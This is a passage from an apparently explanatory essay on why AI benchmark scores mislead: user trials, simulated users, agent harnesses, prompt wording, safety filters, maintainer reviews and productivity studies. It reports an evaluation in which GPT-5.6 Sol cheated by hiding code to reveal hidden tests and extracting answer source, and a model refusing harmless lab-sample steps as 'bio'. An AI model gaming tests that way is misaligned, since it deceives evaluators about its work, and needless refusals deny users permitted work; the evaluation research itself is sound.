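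CNA also quotes Ethan Goh of Stanford, who points out that participants asked about made-up illnesses. Real patients know where it hurts without reading a description, and may be more persistent or more frightened. These differences could make real conversations go better or worse than those in the trial.

*Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) describes a study in which physicians at one hospital watched every conversation. They never had to stop one on preset safety grounds, although they corrected or added to as many as six. That is encouraging for supervised use, but even if 3% of conversations were dangerous enough to stop, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in 98. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company funded it.

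People with medical training have gained more from language models. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists. Clinicians without AI included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases, compared with 57.5% for those who saw suggestions from GPT-5 and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

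This trial isolates the step of judging the answer. The clinicians saw a fixed set of suggestions and couldn't question the model, so poor prompts can't explain the 20-point gap between 57.5% and 77.1%. In the 178 cases where a clinician began with a wrong answer and GPT-5 had the right one, the clinician corrected only 85, or about half. Wrong suggestions did little harm, as only one of 69 initially correct answers became incorrect after the clinician saw a wrong suggestion.

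Bentegeac and colleagues compare their result with three earlier trials. Goh and colleagues found that physicians with a language model did about as well as those with conventional resources, while the model alone beat both groups by 16 points. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, two ways of working with AI raised accuracy from 75% to 82% and 85%, but the AI alone reached 90%. Qazi and colleagues first taught physicians in a lower-middle-income country how to use AI, and those with a model then scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without one.

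Medical students gained even more in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 participants. Students with a model identified the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of rare blood vessel inflammation, 85.3% of the students with a model and none of the others got the diagnosis right.

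The results depend partly on what the comparison group can use, since a model will look more useful compared with nothing than with a good website. In the kidney trial, that group had no other resources, whereas Goh's physicians had their usual references and Bean's control group had the internet. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told KIOS that AI advice is substantially better than none. Bean's trial doesn't contradict him, because every group had some help, but it suggests that people with internet access have a decent alternative.

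### Exam questions as conversations

Medicine could be a special case, since patients rarely know which symptoms matter. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) ran a similar comparison in *ChatBench*, using 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU on mathematics, physics and moral judgements. Paid participants answered them with help from GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. The researchers didn't let them copy and paste the questions, because people usually haven't written their own questions down. Some participants asked the chatbot straight away, and others tried each question themselves first.

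The researchers also asked the models each question 50 times without a user. In their "free-text" test, a model could answer in its own words. The table shows these results beside those of participants who went straight to the chatbot.

| | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with users | Llama alone | Llama with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 99% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| High school mathematics | 85% | 70% | 64% | 62% |
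| College mathematics | 73% | 52% | 41% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 97% | 84% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 72% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

GPT-4o's average lead shrank from 25 points to nine with these users, and to five with people who had tried the questions first. GPT-4o stayed ahead, but a buyer who paid extra for a 25-point advantage would have got much less. A benchmark lead stays the same size only if adding users changes both models' scores by the same number of points, which didn't happen here.

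Some of the mismatch came from the answer format rather than from users. Many leaderboards require a model to answer MMLU questions with a single letter, and scores from that format differed from users' results by 21 points on average, compared with 10 for free-text scores. Letting the model write out an answer is an easy improvement, but the free-text scores still didn't show which questions users would get right. Across individual questions, the correlation between free-text accuracy and users' accuracy was about 0.45, when Chang and colleagues would have expected at least 0.88 if the two were the same.

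Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the user restates the question almost exactly, the model answers and the user submits that answer. To see what went wrong in the others, Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the user answered incorrectly although GPT-4o always answered the question correctly on its own. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. Users had often asked a related but different question, for instance by leaving out a number needed to solve a mathematics problem.

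Most of these failures therefore happened before a correct answer reached the user, whereas in Bean's trial the larger loss came afterwards. The difference may come from the tasks, since a user choosing among four options can easily match a reply to one of them, but a patient has to weigh several possible illnesses without knowing how many are right.

### When users get more from a model

A test without users can also underestimate a system. In ChatBench, people using Llama did better than Llama alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. People using GPT-4o did better than the model alone on 15% and worse on 57%. Llama, the weaker model, made more mistakes, which gave its users more to correct.

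Part of this advantage comes from what users already know. On the moral scenarios, Llama scored 49% alone, and participants using it scored 72%. People without a chatbot scored 79%, so the difference between 49% and 72% can't be attributed to Llama.

In other cases the conversation itself improved the model's answers. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model got right in fewer than 10% of its attempts alone but that a user answered correctly with its help. GPT-4o gave the right answer in 49% of these conversations and Llama in 43%. In about 10% the model moved from a wrong or unclear answer to the right one. These figures show that a model can sometimes solve a problem it almost always fails under the standard prompt. They don't show how often users manage this, because the researchers selected conversations that ended with the user answering correctly.

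Bean and colleagues found a medical example in which Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms of renal colic, the pain of a kidney stone, but a participant steered the conversation back and reached the correct conclusion. Such cases matter most to a regulator who wants to know that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, because a determined user won't stop after one failed attempt.

### Language models in place of users

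Testing with people is slow and expensive, so many researchers use a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the person in a test conversation. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o in this role. It received a scenario, played a patient with no medical knowledge and consulted each of the three models, for 300 conversations in total.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. They were also too alike, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. Their scores did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. With perfect prediction, people's scores would rise ten points for every ten-point rise in the simulated patients' scores. For naming conditions, the estimated change in people's scores was about zero for two models and slightly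 negative for the third.

ChatBench offers some hope of better simulations. Before special training, its simulated user's results had a correlation of about 0.4 with those of real users across questions. The simulated user made too few human mistakes. The free-text test, which had no user, had a higher correlation with real users' results, at 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama. After Chang and colleagues trained the simulated user on real conversations about 60% of the questions, its correlation on the remaining questions rose to 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama, although the Llama result was only slightly better than that of the free-text test. The training also required collecting thousands of conversations with people first.

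Simulated users are also too easy to work with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests. Compared with people, the simulated customers gave more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulated ones in coding and writing. It took a first step towards narrowing the gap by combining pairs of simulated users whose behaviour was complementary.

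In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones, so evaluators can't correct for the error by subtracting a fixed number of points. An agent's success rate also varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the customer, so two evaluators who chose different models could rank closely matched agents in opposite orders. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so they would be least useful to a shop with many such customers.

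## Leaving out the surrounding system and the situation

A test that runs the model without the software a company puts around it tests a different system from the one customers use, even if it simulates the customer perfectly. That software gives the model the company's instructions, documents retrieved by search, tools, and a memory of earlier turns. It also blocks some requests or replies and limits time or spending. All of this is part of the context c in Y(m, u, c, g).

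*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of AI agents on medical tasks, breaks a harness down into three procedures that run in a loop. The first builds the model's input text, the second carries out the model's actions and records the results, and the third determines when to end the task. A model can respond only to the input its harness provides, so a score measures the model and harness together.

### What each part of the system can do

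A single sentence of instructions can change a result. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, gave a small model tasks that required a fact from early in the session, after the harness had deleted the turns containing it. The model succeeded 7.5% of the time, compared with 28.5% when the instructions included a sentence inviting it to repeat in its replies anything it might need later. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) warns that a team's instruction files can stop working when the team changes models.

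Retrieval can supply information that the model lacks, as when Claude 2 did better with the right files, but it can also supply the answer. When Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, let DeepSeek and Qwen models use the web during SWE-bench tasks, 71% of attempts fetched the human-written fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. A programmer with a new bug has no finished fix to download, so she could have learned little from the discarded scores.

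Extra tools can make an agent less successful. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite a case in which reducing an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. Tools can also be incompatible with the grader. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two harnesses gave agents a copy of Node, which runs JavaScript, that differed from the grader's copy. In 13 attempts, an agent rebuilt a component with its own copy and the grader then crashed.

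Under a spending limit, a system that costs more per task solves fewer tasks. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. A buyer with a fixed budget would get about half as many repairs from the second, although the two had similar accuracy. Deleting old turns to save money can raise the cost instead. Lencevicius found that it reduced the number of tokens by 10% to 16% but made the small model's runs 2.9 to 4.0 times as expensive. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and deleting the start of a conversation loses much of that discount.

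### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games in which nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score runs from 0% to 100%. It depends on which levels an agent clears and on how many actions it takes compared with people, and later levels count for more. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at each level of reasoning effort:

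| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $1,000) | Provider Adapter cost (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

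The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are each harness's best, but the first is from maximum effort and the second from high effort. With both harnesses at the same effort level, the gap is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 points at low effort.

The Standard harness keeps a record of moves and visible replies, discards the model's private reasoning after each action, and deletes the oldest turns when the record grows too long. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning and replaces old turns with a summary. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of retaining reasoning and summarising old turns on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the official harness, Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes but not its reasoning, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI made both changes,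 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning effort. Perhaps a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which this harness keeps. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run.

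Lencevicius tried to separate the features by running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games:

| What the harness does | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Deletes old turns, invites notes | 9.2 |
| Summarises old turns, invites notes | 63.1 |
| Summarises old turns, doesn't invite notes | 36.3 |
| Summarises old turns, keeps private reasoning, doesn't invite notes | 71.8 |

Most of the gap closed without the private reasoning, as long as the harness summarised old turns and invited the model to take notes. The exact shares are uncertain. On one game, the third set-up scored 71.4 in one run and 18.1 in the run that replaced it, and counting the earlier run would raise its mean to 49.7. Lencevicius also chose games that already had a large published gap.

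Astra's 62.7% can be compared with other models' scores because every model gets the same minimal interface. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with that interface, about 55 points below Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW's own journalists, had instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. Part of the gain in that comparison came from the harness rather than the new model.

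The 99.9% score is evidence that Astra, together with the memory features its maker provides, can finish almost all of these games efficiently. Developers can buy the same combination, since TNW notes that the features are documented and open to anyone who uses OpenAI's interface. Each provider designs its own features, so a difference between two models' scores in this harness may come from the features rather than the models.

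The 62.7% score reflects the Standard harness as well as the model's own ability, because that harness discards the model's reasoning. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in its products, so discarding it may put them at a disadvantage. OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, 99.9%, but Lencevicius found a similar gap with a Google model. Even when every model is given the same interface, that interface may lower some models' scores more than others'.

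Which harness to use therefore depends on the decision being made. A researcher comparing providers can use the Standard score, while a company that plans to use OpenAI's memory features learns more from the other harness's score. The company can learn little from either score about how the model would handle its staff's work, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

A harness can also contain part of the solution. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, warns that designers can raise scores by adding human instructions or choosing tools to suit the games, without improving performance on anything else. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another.

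This makes some impressive results hard to interpret. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 achieved this score with tools for searching files and running code, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The vendor tested it on 25 games, the same number as in the public set, which anyone can study while building a harness. The official score comes from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

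### How much the harness usually matters

Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often affects leading models' scores on long tasks more than the choice of model does. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than in the standard harness (55.4% versus 45.9%).

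Liu and Han point out that most such comparisons rely on single runs. They tested seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and repeated some runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same harness typically changed the same share. On a larger set of tasks, the scores for two of the harnesses differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models.

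Other studies find that the harness has a small effect. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that the spread between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models ranked in the same order in all three harness settings.

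These findings conflict less than they appear to. When a study includes both weak and strong models, the differences between them make the harness's effect look small. But when a buyer is choosing among a few leading models with similar scores, a few points from the harness may decide her choice.

Averages can also hide large effects in particular combinations of model and harness. One harness, OpenCode, led another by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but trailed it by about nine with Qwen3.8-27B. With the Qwen model, some replies hit a length limit and OpenCode didn't ask for the rest. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in one harness and 69.8% in another, while GLM-5.1 varied by less than a point. Such differences violate the condition that a change of context moves every model's score equally. *When Agents Fail* (2026)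 finds that changing the harness can reverse model rankings within a benchmark.

A single large difference between harnesses should be checked against repeat runs, because scores can also vary when nothing changes. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness shifted GPT-4o's score by 26.7 points, but rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same setup shifted its score by 13.4 points. A buyer who uses an established coding harness can probably expect small differences on average, but she should test her own combination of model and harness, especially if the harness deletes old turns.

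### Lost facts and untidy work

The situation around a task can matter even when the harness stays the same. In Lencevicius's memory test, the damage came from losing something the model had no way to recover. The small model was right every time if it could look up the deleted fact again. Spreading the material over many turns did almost no harm, with 399 of 400 answers correct, compared with all 400 when the same material came in one message. The tasks were easy, though, so harder ones might show more harm.

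Ordinary work contains many facts of this kind. In the Sphinx example, the files don't explain why the company altered its copy of the program. If the programmer tells her agent the reason on Monday and the harness later deletes that turn, the agent can't look it up anywhere. SWE-bench avoids the problem because the issue text and repository stay available throughout the task.

An agent's behavior after losing a fact also matters. Lencevicius's first model usually guessed, while a second model, from another provider, never chose an answer. Their scores were similar, at 7.5% and zero, but the programmer would probably prefer the second. If an agent stops, she can repeat what she said on Monday, whereas a guess may end up in the manual.

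An agent that relies on memory can make errors when data change. For example, it may use a summary it made of a file in the morning, even though a colleague edited the file at noon. ARC-AGI-3 rewards a good memory partly because the rules of its games don't change. A company whose prices or files change during the day needs a test that also measures whether the agent checks for updates.

Information can also be missing from the start. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) gives the example of a task that doesn't say where to save a file, although the grader expects it in a particular location. Failing for that reason shows that the model guessed the location wrongly, not that it couldn't do the work. At a company, an agent might find the answer in a colleague's old code, or find two files that contradict each other.

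Microsoft points out that a SWE-bench task also lacks private code that the model has never seen and a dozen extensions competing for its attention, but reports no measurements of their effect. Kim and colleagues' experiment changed only the request, making it less tidy. To measure the effects of other conditions, a researcher could run each task twice, once as published and once with an outdated guide, a local rule and a colleague's half-finished change added to the repository. The difference in results would show how much each model depends on tidy conditions.

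### Wording, language and culture

A benchmark usually words each task in one way, but users will phrase the same task in many ways. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four older or small models on factual questions and school mathematics, using seven equivalent wordings of each question and collecting five answers to each. Answers to different wordings of a question were more likely to differ in correctness than answers to the same wording. Repeating a single prompt therefore makes a model look more reliable than it will be for people who phrase things differently. It also understates what the model can do, because another wording may succeed where the first always fails.

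A model can give consistent results when the same prompt is repeated and still be sensitive to wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected genes from identical data. Some prompts produced almost the same selection on every run, but slightly rewording the prompt changed the selection. Some of that change may have been legitimate, since the two prompts differed slightly in emphasis.

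The wording of a prompt can also change how models rank. *AlienBench* (2026), which rates the novelty of models' output, ranked models using its usual prompt and five rewordings, then compared the rankings in pairs. The rank correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75, where 1 means the models are in the same order. Some of the differences may be due to chance, because each model gave only 10 responses per rewording. Rankings may also be steadier on questions with definite answers.

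Poor results in another language can also come from how the answers are phrased. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) examined multiple-choice tests that score a model by the probability it gives to each answer. When paraphrases of the answers also counted, the gap between English and Spanish scores shrank. Part of the original gap came from how likely the model was to produce the answers' exact wording. A company with Spanish-speaking customers still needs a test in Spanish, but a translated English benchmark may not accurately measure the difference in performance between the two languages.

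For some requests, culture also affects what counts as a good answer. In *Computational hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) argue that tasks such as writing a letter have several valid results, depending on who reads them and where. They want benchmarks to include people and to measure cultural context as well as output. Two evaluators may therefore disagree about an answer without either being wrong, which makes scores harder to compare.

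### Tests without the product's safeguards

Evaluators testing for dangerous abilities may switch off filters that stay on for customers, because a blocked request doesn't show whether the model could have carried it out. Testing without filters is also useful because filters can fail, and a provider may later relax them for some customers.

A score from a test that leaves out the surrounding system may describe the model's underlying ability well and the product badly. Suppose a model completes 40% of harmful tasks without filters, and the product's filters let through 5% of such requests. If the model does equally well on the requests that get through, a customer succeeds in 2% of attempts. Quoting 40% as the product's success rate would exaggerate the immediate danger twentyfold. But if people can keep trying, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at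 least once, unless the provider notices and closes the account. A regulator therefore needs the result without filters, the result with them, and an estimate of how people will try to get around them.

Filters also affect harmless work. In Lencevicius's memory test, one model refused some steps in 1.1% to 1.6% of multi-turn episodes and labelled the reason "bio". Nearly all of these episodes involved a console for tracking laboratory samples. A test with filters off would miss these refusals, which might be common for a biology laboratory even if most customers rarely see them.

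The tested version can differ from the product in other ways. TNW reports that OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on the ExploitBench benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5% after Astra's launch. The higher score came from a level of reasoning effort that OpenAI doesn't sell for Sol. It may fairly measure what the model can do, but no customer could have got that result.

### What a report must state

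Zhang and colleagues recommend that evaluators who compare models either use the same harness for all of them or vary it deliberately and report how much it matters. In both cases they should disclose the harness. El Filali and Bedar add that the prompt format, settings, tools and starting files are all part of what a test measures. For someone else to interpret a score, the report needs to include:

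- the exact model version and reasoning effort, and whether customers can buy that configuration
- the harness and its version, including its instructions, tools, network access and treatment of old turns
- the limits on time, steps and spending, and the actual cost
- which safeguards were on, and whether refusals counted as failures
- the tasks, their language and starting files, and whether the people who built the harness could study them beforehand
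- the number of runs and wordings, and how much the results varied between them

*The Wording Effect* (2026) proposes publishing a model's best-case and worst-case accuracy across different wordings alongside the usual score. Liu and Han ask for a rerun to be reported alongside any difference between harnesses.

A fuller statement of the ARC-AGI-3 result would be that GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness, scored 99.9% on unpublished games at a cost of $18,817. A reader would also need to know how much the score changes on a second run, which ARC Prize's policy of using one run doesn't show.

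## Leaving out the standard that work must meet in use

A buyer may know a benchmark's harness, settings and costs without knowing whether work that passes the test would satisfy her staff. SWE-bench uses hidden tests in place of the colleague who would review the Sphinx patch, but those tests check only the behavior they were written to check.

The tests can pass a patch that the project would refuse, and they can fail one that it would accept. Let s be the share of patches that pass, a the share of passing patches that the people who use the code would accept, and b the share of failing patches that they would accept. The share of all patches that they would accept is then:

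U = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose that 60% of patches pass, and that users would accept 50% of those and 4% of the patches that fail. Users would then accept 31.6% of all patches, so the 60% score is almost twice the share they would accept. For the two figures to match, users would have to accept 75% of the patches that failed.

### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, and 265 of these patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

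The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore reports each model's result as a percentage of this human baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. Every human patch passes the benchmark's tests, so the same adjustment leaves the automatic scores unchanged.

After this adjustment, the automatic scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23% of all the patches, or 33% after adjustment. These figures assume that maintainers would have refused every patch that failed the tests.

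Whether to adjust the figure depends on why the maintainers refused a third of the human patches. If they were inconsistent, they probably refused some good AI patches too, and the adjusted figure is fairer. If the projects have become stricter, the old patches would fall short today, and a buyer should use the unadjusted figure. The maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to acceptance on average, which suggests that many of the refused patches were nearly acceptable.

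The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%, so the model with 34% of its patches accepted could be at 42% to 62% of the human level. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the difference between them may only reflect those two people's tastes.

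Maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some patches didn't resolve the issue or contained bugs, some broke other code, and some were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The reason matters to a buyer because her staff can tidy up a clumsy patch, but if a patch passes the tests without fixing the fault, they may not notice until a customer complains.

The mix of reasons for rejecting patches changed from model to model in ways that the score doesn't show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more patches that maintainers accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but also more that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. With Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers accepted hardly rose, but many more fell short only on code quality.

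METR found weak evidence that the gap between automatic scores and acceptance is growing. The scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, which hadn't led the field at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the scores.

Each agent submitted a patch once and never saw the reviewer's comments, whereas a human programmer would usually revise the work in response to them. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects better prompting would fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the percentages may be out of date.

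### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI has looked for the opposite error. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a review of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 82 problems (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, the tests for a problem from pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function named "get_annotation". The problem description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. A problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one fault, but its tests cover three because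 the original pull request fixed all three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

Such tests were reasonable in their original setting, because a programmer who adds tests to a pull request wants to check that particular change and has no reason to allow for every other way of making it. They become a problem when a benchmark uses them to judge someone else's solution.

METR's maintainers seem to have found far fewer unfair tests, but their sample was very different from OpenAI's. They looked at 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The patches came from a pilot and a later check, so they weren't a random sample. Even in a random sample of 27 issues, finding one would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are likely to be concentrated. If none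 of the other 362 problems had such flaws, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the benchmark.

OpenAI's engineers judged whether a problem would cause correct solutions to fail, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular failed patch was correct. A patch can fail an unfair test and still be wrong, so most of the problems that a strong model fails could have unfair tests even if few of the rejected patches are correct.

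Unfair tests matter most when leading models have similar, high scores. These models already solve most of the fair problems, so a two-point lead may come from guessing a function's name or from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that wasn't explicitly requested in the issue. In its reasoning, the model correctly recalled which version of Django had introduced the parameter.

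OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after a second audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the whole set. In a separate review, AI agents investigated the same tasks and a researcher, who made the final decisions, judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the whole set.

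This audit found that some tests were too strict and some descriptions were incomplete or misleading, so correct work could fail. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named insufficient checking as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. The true share may be higher, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts and may well have missed tasks that were too easy to pass.

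A model with the leading score of 80.3% fails 144 of the 731 tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers considered broken. It may have benefited from lenient tests, guessed what the description left out or remembered the original repair. Correcting the tests would remove some of its passes and add others, so nobody can tell from the audit alone whether its score would go up or down.

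### How the scoring rule changes the result

A grader can correctly mark every answer right or wrong and still not record how serious the mistakes are. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition and collected 20 independent scripts, each meant to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. Three scripts didn't run. Eight did about as well as the middling human entries, but two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, on a scale where 0.8 counts as a large effect.

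Another script had a typical error of about three standard deviations. A pass-or-fail grader would give it the same grade as the two absurd ones. But it might do more harm in use, because anyone who saw an error of 100 billion would throw the result away, while a smaller error could end up in a report. This was one task and one model, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur elsewhere.

The scoring rule can also change a headline figure severalfold. METR often reports a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when scored by SWE-bench's tests, but about eight minutes when scored by the maintainers' decisions. Both estimates are rough, because SWE-bench has few long tasks and METR had to extrapolate.

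In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on its own software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids as cheating. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that set out the expected answer.

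| How METR counts cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in each case. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval for the 71-hour figure is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of what the model can do.

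Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for a buyer, because her programmers have no hidden answer for an agent to find, and a patch designed to fool a test is worthless to them. But a model that cheats may have been able to do the task honestly, so 11.3 hours could understate its capability. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities would need to know how well the model does when it can't cheat. The wording of the instructions may matter too, since METR believes it can affect how often models cheat.

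### Whether the work saves time

Acceptance by a reviewer is closer to what the buyer wants than a passed test, but she is paying to save time. Suppose that writing a patch by hand takes h minutes, and that instructing an agent and reviewing its patch takes r minutes. If a programmer accepts a share U of the agent's patches and writes the others herself, her average saving per patch is:

U × h − r

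If h is 60 minutes and r is 15, accepting every patch that passed the tests in METR's study would make U 58% and save her about 20 minutes per patch. At the maintainers' unadjusted rate of 23%, she would lose about a minute per patch. The calculation understates the agent's value if a rejected patch needs only minor fixes, but it shows how a model with a respectable score could slow someone down.

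*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by METR, found such a slowdown. The researchers recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each one. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

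Work took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%. The best models at the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects very well, and worked on large and complex code. The AI was unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues think AI could still help people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

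The trial also shows why counting lines of code is a poor way to measure progress. When developers could use AI, they took longer but wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected the work to take.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. By then the developers had better tools, including agents such as Claude Code. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time when working with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include no effect.

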